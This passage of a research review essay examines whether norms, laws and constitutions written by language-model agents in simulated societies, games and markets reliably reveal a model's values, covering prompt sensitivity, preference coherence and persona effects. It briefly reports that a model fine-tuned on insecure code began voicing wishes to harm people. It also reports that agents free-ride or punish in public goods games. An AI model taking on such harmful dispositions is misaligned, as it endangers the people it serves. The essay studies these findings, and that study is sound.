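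The model clearly made a difference, but the rise for Claude is an average over five runs, and in two of them cooperation never took off. First-generation agents gave an average of 44% and 47% in those two runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails if initial generosity is below some threshold. That is plausible, but with only five runs, the two failures would have the two lowest starting figures one time in ten by chance. Someone who ran the experiment once would have had a 40% chance of reporting that Claude's agents don't cooperate.

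The final strategies reflect both what each model favours and nine rounds of elimination by wealth. The new agents show more clearly what each model favours. In the best run of each model, new Claude agents were frequently more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Vallinder and Hughes call this evidence anecdotal and suggest testing new agents against a fixed background population. That would be the most useful follow-up for reading a model's values, because it would separate the model's contribution to the rules from the effects of elimination.

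In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished in 14% of encounters and made their societies much poorer. Claude societies became somewhat richer, although their agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, a handful of times in the whole experiment. The prompt's warning that agents could be punished may have been enough to cause this gain, or the gain may have been chance.

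### Rewards, punishments and free-riding

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose whether to live under sanctions at all. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each, an agent first joins a group that allows sanctions or one that doesn't, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In a group of $n$ agents, agent $i$ contributes $c_i$ and earns

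$$20 - c_i + \frac{1.6}{n}\sum_j c_j.$$

When all seven agents are in one group, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes. Agents in the sanctioning group get 20 extra tokens and can spend one to give another member one token or take three away. The prompt explains the payoffs but doesn't give the agents a goal.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less |
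|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, struggle to cooperate. Their averages show this for the models they tested, but the word "corrupted" goes too far. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differ from the other models in more than reasoning. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with the reasoning setting, although free-riding also rose at the highest setting, which was run only once. The result is better treated as a finding about a few early reasoning models than about reasoning in general.

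Those models are now old, and the contrast may not have lasted. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark, reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, with or without reasoning switched on. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* recounts earlier work that found a cooperative bias in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One-off and repeated games aren't directly comparable, because an agent that will play again has a reputation to protect. Still, the newer result is a reason to doubt that cooperation is a settled trait of language models. The most effective remedies in *CoopEval* were binding contracts and third-party mediators, which suggests that much of the agents' cooperation depends on the institutions around them.

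In the public goods game, every model rewarded more often than it punished. No model's ratio of punishments to rewards exceeded 0.88, compared with 1.66 for human players in the original experiment. Leniency could explain this pattern, which recalls the constitutions by GPT-OSS-120B that never included punishment by peers. But agents that cared only about the group's total would also prefer rewards, because a reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens between them.

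*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether such sanctions maintain anything. The option to punish raises final-round contributions by about twelve tokens among people, but it produced no gain among the models at any scale tested. The agents punished the wrong players, and where this habit was strongest they targeted the most conspicuous contributor in round 1, before there was anything to retaliate for. The paper treats this as a secondary observation that needs replication. If it holds up, cooperation in such groups would probably fail the removal test, since sanctions that have no effect when added are unlikely to be sustaining the behaviour. The cooperation would then not count as a norm, but it would be better evidence about the model because each copy would have brought it to the group.

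### Constitutions that compete for a score

In the donor game, agents with poor strategies disappeared. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, applied the same treatment to whole constitutions. Their setting is a grid world like the one that Niranjani and colleagues used, with three agents on each team and an Overseer that eliminates the lowest contributor. GPT-OSS-120B plays the agents and also revises the constitution. A search program runs each version in the simulation, scores it, and mostly builds on the versions that score well. The score is

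$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

where $P$ is how much of their building projects the teams complete, $V$ is the share of agents still alive at the end, and $C$ is the frequency of aggression, each between 0 and 1. The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so $V$ cannot exceed one third and $S$ cannot exceed 0.6.

The winning constitution had an average score of 0.556. A short one with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest averaged 0.249, one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt averaged 0.332, and a deliberately hostile one scored zero. Survival was identical under the first three, so almost all of the difference came from productivity. The winner has seven rules in order of priority, starting with an instruction to deposit needed resources immediately and ending with a ban on aggression except in response to an attack. Agents following it spent 0.9% of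 their actions on communication, compared with 62.2% under the helpful, harmless and honest rules.

Kumar and colleagues write that the search maximised welfare "without explicit guidance toward cooperation". This is hard to accept, because the welfare formula deducts points for every act of aggression. A peaceful constitution would win whether the model that wrote it preferred peace or aggression, so the final text would look the same in either case. Suppose the model wrote a ban on aggression into only one revision in ten. Over 30 revisions, the chance of at least one ban would be $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$, and the search would tend to keep it.

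Selection did not entirely remove the influence of the model that wrote the constitutions. Three searches that each used a single population of constitutions peaked at 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, and the worst got stuck with agents that talked too much. A search can only choose among drafts the model produces, so the model's habits affect how quickly the search finds a good rule. Those habits would be easiest to see in the rejected drafts.

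Claude's constitution is more informative than one would expect from its score. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print doesn't give the formula and says there is no explicit winner. Claude therefore had to decide for itself what would make a good society in this world. It put survival first and cooperation second, and it banned attacks and theft "unless survival demands". It probably put survival first because the prompt emphasizes elimination. The exception to the ban is more interesting because the prompt didn't ask for one, but a single draft is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

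### Voting on how much to fish

Votes are another way to select rules. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had agents share a lake of fish. If $R$ is the stock left after a round's fishing, the next round begins with

$$R + rR\left(1 - \frac{R}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the most the lake can hold and $r$ is the growth rate, 0.2 in a harsh version and 0.6 in a rich one. The agents never see this formula or any table of payoffs. They choose how hard to fish, may pay to punish someone, and learn how a few of their peers are doing. Each then proposes a norm in plain words, everyone votes, and the winning text goes into all the prompts for the next round.

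Each agent also starts with a belief, either altruistic, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or selfish, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The altruists lasted longer only with the larger models in the harsh lake, which suggests that the experimenter's starting text did not determine the result. In the rich lake, the choice among seven models explained 28% of the variation in how long societies survived, while the mix of altruistic and selfish agents explained 2%.

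Voting also helped societies last longer. In a test on three of the models, societies without voting or information about successful peers lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Adding only information about peers raised this to 17.6, while adding only voting raised it to 27.1. Selfish agents that voted but could not see which peers were successful lasted 38.2 rounds, so copying successful peers may sometimes do harm when those peers are overfishing.

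The starting belief faded while the model's influence remained, which is encouraging for anyone reading models through their norms. But Gupta and colleagues' statistics imply that about 65% of the variation in the rich lake, and 80% in the harsh one, was between runs with the same model and starting mix. And survival depends on skill as well as values. When Gupta and colleagues compared the norms themselves, they found that models from one developer tended to resemble each other, and that starting beliefs again made little difference. However, they measured only how similar the agents' norms were within a society, not what the norms required.

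In the norms they wrote, DeepSeek-R1's agents quickly adjusted the fishing effort they recommended and cautiously raised it after round 40, while GPT-4o's agents left their target almost unchanged. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as an exploratory bias in DeepSeek-R1 and a conservative or altruistic one in GPT-4o. The unchanging target could also mean that GPT-4o's agents failed to work out how fast the fish were recovering. Telling both societies the growth rate would help to distinguish these explanations. If GPT-4o's agents still voted for small catches when they knew the lake could support larger ones, ignorance would no longer explain their restraint.

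## Whether the same model writes the same rules under changed instructions

GPT-4o's agents barely changed their fishing target, but they had all read much the same description of the lake. Nobody knows what they would have voted for if the experimenters had reworded that description or replaced the lake with a shared pasture. The same doubt applies to most of the experiments so far, because researchers tend to use one set of instructions throughout.

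Stability is the degree to which a tendency persists when the wording, persona, setting and run change. People use the word for at least three findings that can come apart:

- *Agreement between runs of one brief.* The repeat sessions in Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies, two per combination for most model families, mainly test this.
- *Agreement between paraphrases.* Agents asked to "propose a rule" should write roughly what they would write if asked to "suggest a law".
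- *Agreement between worlds.* A model that protects penniless members of a town should also protect unlucky members of a fishing village.

An agent whose software always picks the most probable answer will give the same answer in nearly every run, but it may still reverse its vote when someone rewords the question. A normative disposition has to cover a range of situations, so agreement between worlds matters most for reading a model's values. Testing this kind of agreement also takes the most resources, which is probably why such tests are rare.

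### Putting a number on it

Suppose researchers want to know whether some models protect weak members more than others do. They pick a feature that coders can score in any constitution, such as the percentage of clauses that protect members who cannot contribute. Every model writes under the same $k$ briefs, with $r$ runs of each, and the researchers average each model's scores. A measure of how far those averages reflect lasting differences between the models is

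$$G = \frac{V(\text{model})}{V(\text{model}) + \dfrac{V(\text{model} \times \text{brief})}{k} + \dfrac{V(\text{run})}{kr}}$$

where $V$ stands for variance, the usual measure of spread.

- $V(\text{model})$ is the spread between the models' long-run averages over all briefs of the kind in question. It is large if some models really do write more protective clauses than others.
- $V(\text{model} \times \text{brief})$ is the spread that arises because models react differently to particular briefs. It is large if Claude is more protective than Gemini in a town but less protective in a fishing village.
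- $V(\text{run})$ is the chance variation between runs of one model under one brief.

The denominator is the total spread the researchers should expect between the models' averages, so $G$ is the share of that spread that would carry over to new briefs. It ranges from 0 to 1. Psychologists call this a generalizability coefficient and use it to decide, for example, how many examiners should mark a test.

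The variances in the next table are invented. They are 4 for the model, 12 for the model's reaction to the brief and 24 for the run.

| Design | Calculation | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| One brief, run once | 4 / (4 + 12 + 24) | 0.10 |
| One brief, run 100 times | 4 / (4 + 12 + 0.24) | 0.25 |
| Six briefs, run four times each | 4 / (4 + 2 + 1) | 0.57 |
| 24 briefs, run once each | 4 / (4 + 0.5 + 1) | 0.73 |

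A hundred runs of one brief give a lower $G$ than 24 runs spread over six briefs. More repetition wouldn't help, because it shrinks only the last term, and with these variances $G$ can't exceed 4/16 for a single brief. Repeating one brief therefore cannot show stability, however consistent the results look. Running 24 briefs once each gives the highest $G$, but then nobody can separate the model's reaction to a brief from chance, so it is worth running each brief at least twice.

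The formula for $G$ leaves out any effect that a brief has on all the models equally, because such an effect doesn't change the comparison between them. For example, a brief that dwells on hardship will probably lead all the models to write more protective clauses. This does matter for a claim about one model alone, such as "a tenth of this model's clauses protect the weak", and researchers should then add $V(\text{brief})/k$ to the denominator. With an invented value of 20 for $V(\text{brief})$, the result for the design with six briefs drops from 0.57 to 0.39.

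$G$ is also close to zero whenever the models agree. All six families in the assemblies banned digital slavery every time, so there is no spread between models on that rule to measure. For a rule that every model writes, it makes more sense to count the share of briefs under which it appears. $G$ applies only to the kind of brief used to calculate it, so a high value from six paraphrases of one town's brief is not evidence that the models would be as consistent with briefs about fishing villages.

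### Wording, answer format and option order

No rule-writing experiment described so far provides the variances needed to calculate $G$. The closest evidence comes from studies that ask models for opinions or choices, and much of it is discouraging.

An early study, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), gave GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model the Political Compass Test, which asks people to agree or disagree with 62 propositions and places them on an economic and a social scale. The researchers put each proposition to the models with ten versions of the opening question, changing little more than "opinion" to "view". Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". When the models answered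 in free text instead of multiple choice, their usual answer changed on roughly a third of the propositions, always from agreement to disagreement.

Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, even though many of their individual opinions changed. Röttger and colleagues recommend making "local" claims, which name the setting they come from. The evidence supports the local claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6's agents taxed idleness in a town whose brief condemned it. That claim is narrower than the global claim that Claude dislikes idleness.

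Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often changed a model's replies by more than the typical difference between countries. In a separate task, where the models compared job applicants' cover letters, the largest single effect came from asking for reasons before the rating. This order could also matter when agents vote on laws. Experiments differ in whether the form asks for the reason or the vote first, and researchers rarely treat that as a choice that could affect the result.

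Those models are old too, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2. The models read pairs of short stories, each about the violation of one of seven moral principles, and picked the worse violation. The researchers sorted the stories into six sets by severity and presented each set in both orders, for 30 comparisons across the five models. In 26 of the 30, swapping the order changed the ranking of the principles or, where no ranking fitted, changed which choices were inconsistent. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets.

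The figure of 26 somewhat overstates how much the rankings changed. Seven principles have 5,040 possible rankings, so even a swap between two nearly tied principles counts as a change. The stories in a set were similar in severity, which makes near-ties likely. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 cases where the choices fit a single ranking. The models also answered without a reasoning stage, and agents that reason before voting might be more consistent.

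Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can mislead. When they pooled all of a model's choices, four of the five models produced clear and nearly identical rankings, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from any single set. $G$ also relies on averages, so a high value could describe an "average constitution" that the model never writes. Researchers who report $G$ should publish the individual constitutions with it.

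Rewording a prompt may change a model's responses less on concrete tasks than on abstract ones. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five versions of each prompt, each rewritten for clarity by a different model. Scores on a standard values questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average between versions, while decisions in described scenarios varied by 2.5%. Drafting a law is more like making a decision than answering a questionnaire, especially if the law sets amounts and exemptions. That is some reason to expect rewording to change the laws agents write less than the opinions they state, although rewriting a prompt for clarity is a smaller change than moving the agents to another world.

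### The case for coherent preferences

If models' answers were as arbitrary as some of these results suggest, their choices should contradict one another all the time. In large models they mostly don't. The best-known evidence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders. Then they fitted a model in which each outcome $x$ has an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

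$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the gap into a probability, with no gap giving one half. The larger the language model, the better this equation predicted choices it had not been fitted to. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether wording affected their results. They translated the questions, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and surrounded the questions with software logs. The values they inferred for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across all these changes.

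In an earlier study, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison between countries with two answer scales. On a four-point scale that forced a choice, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. The forced choices may still help predict what a model would do when it has to break ties, as in a law that rations medicine. But a preference that disappears when the model has a neutral option is weak evidence of a value. An option to abstain could matter just as much when agents vote on laws.

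Later work has largely confirmed the coherence. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report that economic choices were free of cycles at rates between 0.957 and 1.000, depending on the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave choices consequences by having 20 models carry out whichever task they picked. More capable models had fewer cycles when choosing between questions to answer. The evidence is weaker for occupational tasks, because several models strongly favoured options in a particular position. When the researchers excluded those models, the link between capability and coherence lost statistical significance on both of their measures for occupational tasks and on one of the two for questions.

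In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted values to the choices of seven recent models and predicted 94.4% of new choices correctly. Accuracy was lowest, at 92.1%, for policies, the category closest to laws. They then tried to use the models' preferences as incentives for better work but, according to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, found no reliable effect.

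These results conflict less with the research on wording than they seem to, because coherence and stability are different properties. A model is coherent if its choices are consistent when a researcher collects them in one way, and stable if they stay consistent when the researcher collects them in different ways. A model can have one property without the other. In Wasson and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's choices fitted a single ranking in 9 of 12 presentations, but the result stayed the same in only one of its six sets when the order of the stories changed.

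The size of the differences between outcomes also affects how consistent a model appears. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes range from trivial gifts to saving a child's life. Any model that ranks saving the child far above the gifts in every format will produce a high correlation, even if the order of hundreds of outcomes in between changes. Wasson and colleagues compared violations of similar severity, where a small nudge is enough to change the order. Mazeika and colleagues interpret a habit of always picking "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference. If they are right, many of the reversals are ties rather than contradictions, but the model still lacks a fine ranking of those options.

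For legislation, this suggests that a model will probably prefer almost any sensible welfare law to a law permitting torture, however the question is worded. Its choice between a tax on the idle and a bonus for the busy is much more likely to depend on the wording. Most of the interesting differences between the constitutions in these experiments are like the choice between the tax and the bonus.

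### One ranking or several

Even when the wording is fixed, a model may not have a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models choose repeatedly between pairs of people in a runaway-car dilemma, between jokes, and between items in two factual lists. A small version of GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around one ranking could not explain these inconsistencies, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. A mixture of several rankings, with the model using one of them for each choice, often predicted the choices better.

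Suppose a model's agents write a strict labour code 60% of the time and a lenient one 40% of the time. Two runs will produce different codes 48% of the time, and averaging many runs will give a moderate code that the agents never write. Researchers should look at the whole spread of constitutions before averaging them.

Chawla and colleagues go further and suggest that models hold plural preferences, picked up from the many people who wrote their training text. Their results on factual lists make that harder to believe. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's choices about which of two American cities has more people took the equivalent of almost five rankings. Cities have only one order by population, so the extra rankings must reflect patchy knowledge or some quirk in how the model answers. The same faults could produce several rankings in a moral dilemma. But Gemma 4 31B's choices could be explained with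 one ranking for the car dilemma and one for each factual list, so multiple rankings aren't inevitable.

Training can produce a preference that resists pressure. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, in varying proportions. The resulting lean carried over, more weakly, to questions outside the training set. They then tried to change the answers of Llama 3.1 8B. One intervention, called Override, involved no further training. It flipped 58% of answers in models that had been neutral after both the first and the last stage of training, but only 2% in models that had leaned Republican after both. If commercial models are similar, their rules should be more stable on topics where the developer trained consistently in one direction than on topics where the training was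 mixed or didn't cover them.

### Changing the rules of the market

Briefs differ in more than wording. They also set the procedure by which agents act on one another, and Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, shows how much this can matter. Four buyers and four sellers trade a single good. The buyers value it at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. Three trades exhaust the useful exchanges and create a total gain of 120. Chupilkin kept the values, costs and payoff instructions the same and changed only the rules of exchange:

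- In a *call market*, everyone submits a sealed price and the software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In a *posted-offer* market, sellers name prices and buyers accept or pass. A *posted-bid* market reverses the roles.
- In a *continuous double auction*, agents arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or post their own.
- In *bilateral bargaining*, the software pairs agents at random and each makes one proposal.

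The table gives the percentage of the possible gain that the agents realised. Each entry is an average over ten markets with five periods each, except the averages by model, which are calculated from the other entries.

| | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted offer | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
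| Posted bid | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

Changing the market moved the average by 32 points and changing the model moved it by 24, so Chupilkin is right to call the two effects comparable. More strikingly, Gemini was the best of the four models in the call market and by far the worst in the double auction. Anyone who ran only one of these markets would have drawn a confident but misleading conclusion about Gemini.

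These figures also give an estimate of $G$ from real data, with the five markets in place of briefs. The estimated variance between models is about 48. The variance from models reacting differently to each market is about 263, which includes some chance variation because the table reports only averages. $G$ is then about 0.15 for a single market and 0.48 for all five together. With only four models, these values are very rough, and the true ones could be close to zero. By these estimates, a model's reaction to a particular market has over five times the variance of its lasting tendency, a worse ratio than in the invented example.

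Chupilkin measured how well agents traded, not which rules they wrote, so the numbers don't apply directly to constitutions. But assemblies and town halls also follow procedures. Emergence World's votes closed as soon as a measure reached 70%, and the assemblies left the drafting to one Secretary. A secret ballot or a rotating drafter might change the laws as much as a different model would, so researchers should vary the procedure at least once before attributing laws to a model.

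### An experiment that varies everything together

The towns leave several explanations tangled, because the seed text, the roles and the world were the same in all five. Within each model family, the assemblies varied only whether the Hegemon attended and whether humans could enter. A crossed experiment that varied more of the brief would separate the explanations. "Crossed" means that every version of one ingredient appears with every version of the others. One possible design, based on Emergence World, is:

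| Ingredient | Versions |
|---|---|
| Seed text | the original five articles; an amendment procedure and nothing else |
| Roles | the ten original descriptions; the same ten occupations with no advice about what to propose |
| World | a town with credits; a fishing village; a laboratory with shared computers |
| Wording | the original; a paraphrase by someone outside the project |

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 briefs. With four models and two runs of each brief, there are 192 runs. At two simulated days each, they would take 384 days, about five times the 75 days the five published towns would have taken if each had finished its 15 days. A balanced half of the briefs would need half as many runs and would still show the main effect of each ingredient, but the effects of some combinations would be harder to tell apart.

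Crossing the ingredients is better than changing one at a time because they can work together. For example, agents might propose an inaction tax only when a role recommends taxes and the seed text also condemns stagnation. Removing either one would then eliminate the tax, so two separate experiments would each appear to have found its sole cause. If Claude's agents still proposed an inaction tax in a fishing village with neutral roles and a bare seed text, the model would be a much better explanation than the instructions.

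Someone then has to compare the laws without knowing where they came from. Before coding begins, an assistant should remove the names of models and agents and replace words like "credits" and "fish" with "the resource". Two coders who have not read the briefs would then record what each clause requires, who must comply, what the penalty is and who is exempt. They will need practice to agree, since Ricaud and Galushko's coders often disagreed even about much broader themes. The coders should also guess which model wrote each text. If their guesses are better than chance, they are recognizing the models' prose styles, and the blinding is incomplete.

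Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, which would be particularly useful here. With 24 briefs and dozens of possible features, some rule will look characteristic of a model by chance. Before the first run, the researchers should publish the coding manual and name the features they expect to differ.

Counting the 24 briefs as separate can overstate $G$, because they contain only three worlds. If models react mainly to the world, the effective number of briefs is closer to three. If the whole invented variance of 12 comes from the world, for example, counting 24 separate briefs gives a $G$ of 0.80, but the correct figure is 4 / (4 + 12/3 + 24/48), or 0.47. Using six worlds and alternating the two wordings between them would raise $G$ to 0.62 with the same 192 runs. Doubling the number of runs in the original three worlds would raise it only to 0.48.

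## Rules written in character

Half of the briefs in the crossed experiment would keep the occupations in the role descriptions but drop the advice about what to propose. An agent told only that it is an engineer would still be playing a character. Some researchers think a chatbot with no assigned role is playing one too. If they are right, every rule is written in character, and a further argument is needed to link the character's values to the model's.

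### Role-play all the way down

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from the fact that a pre-trained model continues text. If the text opens with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. The model will continue a script about a rejected lover or a rogue computer just as readily, since its training data contain plenty of both. The paper calls the model, together with the software that samples from it, a simulator, and calls the characters it produces simulacra.

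A simulator narrows down its character as the text goes on, rather than settling on one in advance. "Role play with large language models" illustrates this with a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object. The model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object, so if the player regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Personas work the same way. A brief rules out most characters, and each later line of text rules out more, so two agents that start with the same brief may be rather different characters by the time they write a law.

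On this view a simulacrum can appear to have values, but the simulator has no preferences or goals of its own, and there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the base model (the model before fine-tuning). This seems a serious objection to reading a model's values from its agents' rules, but it is weaker if a value is just a pattern of behaviour, as Schwitzgebel's account allows. If nearly all of a simulator's characters protect the weak, that tendency is worth knowing about whether or not the simulator has preferences of its own. Shanahan and colleagues also confine their argument to base models, while the agents in the assemblies and towns run on models that developers have trained further.

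### The assistant as a default character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to those models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, into the character users normally meet. They think it is reasonable to attribute values to the Assistant, as readers do to a character in a novel, but riskier to attribute them to the network.

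Marks and colleagues draw part of their evidence from training whose effects spread further than intended. A model trained to write insecure code also began expressing wishes to harm people, but this broad change did not occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. They explain the difference by the sort of character each response suggests, since someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request probably isn't. They leave open whether the network behind the Assistant has aims of its own or is more like an engine that runs the character and has none.

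In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and recorded the models' average internal activity for each role. The main direction of variation ran from roles like ghost and bard to roles like evaluator and consultant, and the models' default character, the Assistant, sat almost at the consultant end. Pushing the activity away from that end made the models more likely to take on other identities. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotionally distressed users and questions about the model's own workings moved them away.

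These results suggest that some texts in the experiments are closer to the default character than others. The neutral Secretary, who drafts every constitution in the assemblies, resembles the summarisers and moderators that Lu and colleagues found most similar to the Assistant, so the drafts may reflect the default character more than the debaters' speeches do. Emergence World has features that could move agents away from the default character. Every agent there has a "soul", a list where it can record its deepest convictions, and one role includes an instruction to challenge one's own core beliefs. A law from the second week might therefore come from a noticeably different character than a law from the first day. Checking this would require access to the models' internals, which outsiders do not have for Claude, Gemini or Grok.

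### Whose values a rule shows

A rule could reflect the values of the assigned persona, those of the model's default character, or neither, as when an agent repeats a stray phrase from its prompt. In Anagnou and Salge's terms, the persona's stakes are context-level and the default character's are emulated. The default character matters most for reading a model's values because it should return once the persona is removed.

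Leaving out the persona does not fully settle the question. *NomicLaw*'s agents had none, so their laws presumably came from the default character. But *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) points out that when a model shows moral leanings without an assigned persona, it is unclear whether they are internal tendencies or the effect of an implicit persona. This may not matter much for prediction. If the same default character appears whenever no persona is assigned, its leanings are stable under those conditions, and researchers can test how many assigned personas leave them unchanged.

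The best measurement of how far personas move a model comes from Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. Fifteen models answered the 30 questions of a standard moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each, while playing each of 100 personas. Let $\sigma_{pq}$ be the standard deviation of persona $p$'s repeated answers to question $q$, and let $\tau_q$ be the standard deviation of the personas' average answers to that question. Costa and colleagues define

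$$R = \frac{1}{\text{average of } \sigma_{pq}}, \qquad S = \text{average of } \tau_q.$$

Robustness, $R$, is high when a model answers consistently within a role. Susceptibility, $S$, is high when changing the role changes the answers. $R$ was about 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which corresponds to a typical variation of 0.009 points, and about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4, which corresponds to 0.3 points. $S$ was between 0.66 and 1.04 points for every model. For Claude, changing the role therefore moved the answers at least 70 times as much as repeating a question in the same role did.

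A "robust" model in this sense plays an assigned character consistently, which is different from keeping its own values whatever character it plays. If Claude's agents pass the same law in run after run with the same ten roles, they are doing roughly what we would expect of a consistent actor, so we learn little about the default character from the repetition until someone changes the roles. The towns' agents were probably less consistent than these figures imply, because Costa and colleagues used a setting that makes sampling nearly deterministic, whereas Akkil and colleagues used the developers' default settings.

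Costa and colleagues attribute robustness to post-training (everything after pre-training) because model family explains 96% of its variation. They attribute susceptibility to pre-training because it differs so little between models. The second attribution is weaker, because family still explained 54% of the variation in susceptibility. Chance could produce that figure with only 15 models, but that doesn't rule out an effect of family. A comparison with base models would test the attribution more directly.

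Personas may also fade over time. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in 18-turn conversations. The models' descriptions of themselves stayed in character throughout, but observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed the persona tended to decline. A researcher who only asked the agent about itself would miss this decline. Emergence World repeats the role description at every turn, which may slow the fading. If Flora's persona fades anyway, Flora's later proposals should have less to do with idleness than the first day's inaction tax did.

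### The Hegemon

The Hegemon was supposed to resist every other character in the assemblies. The table shows how often it voted against a provision in Ricaud and Galushko's sessions, with the Libertarian for comparison.

| | All families | Mistral | Elephant | For contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemon | 25.4% | 0% | 0% | 93.9% (Z-AI) |
| Libertarian | 14.9% | 3% | 0% | 37.2% (Gemini) |

Z-AI's figure comes from only two sessions, but in them the same model rejected nearly every clause as the Hegemon and approved most clauses in its other roles. That difference is too large to dismiss. The Hegemon's votes therefore reflect the assigned persona and are almost no evidence of Z-AI's own preferences.

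The opening proposals from Mistral's Hegemon and Elephant's Hegemon were already indistinguishable from the cooperative debaters' proposals. Each Hegemon wrote its proposals without seeing anyone else's, so pressure from the other debaters cannot explain the similarity.

A model that has a document on authoritarian rule and instructions to argue for it, but still writes a friendly bill of rights, might have a default character so averse to domination that it shows through the role. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. In that study, 18 model versions played 800 characters from fiction, and other models scored how faithful each performance was. The average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Villains who should have schemed often shouted and threatened instead. Yi and colleagues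 attribute this to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation.

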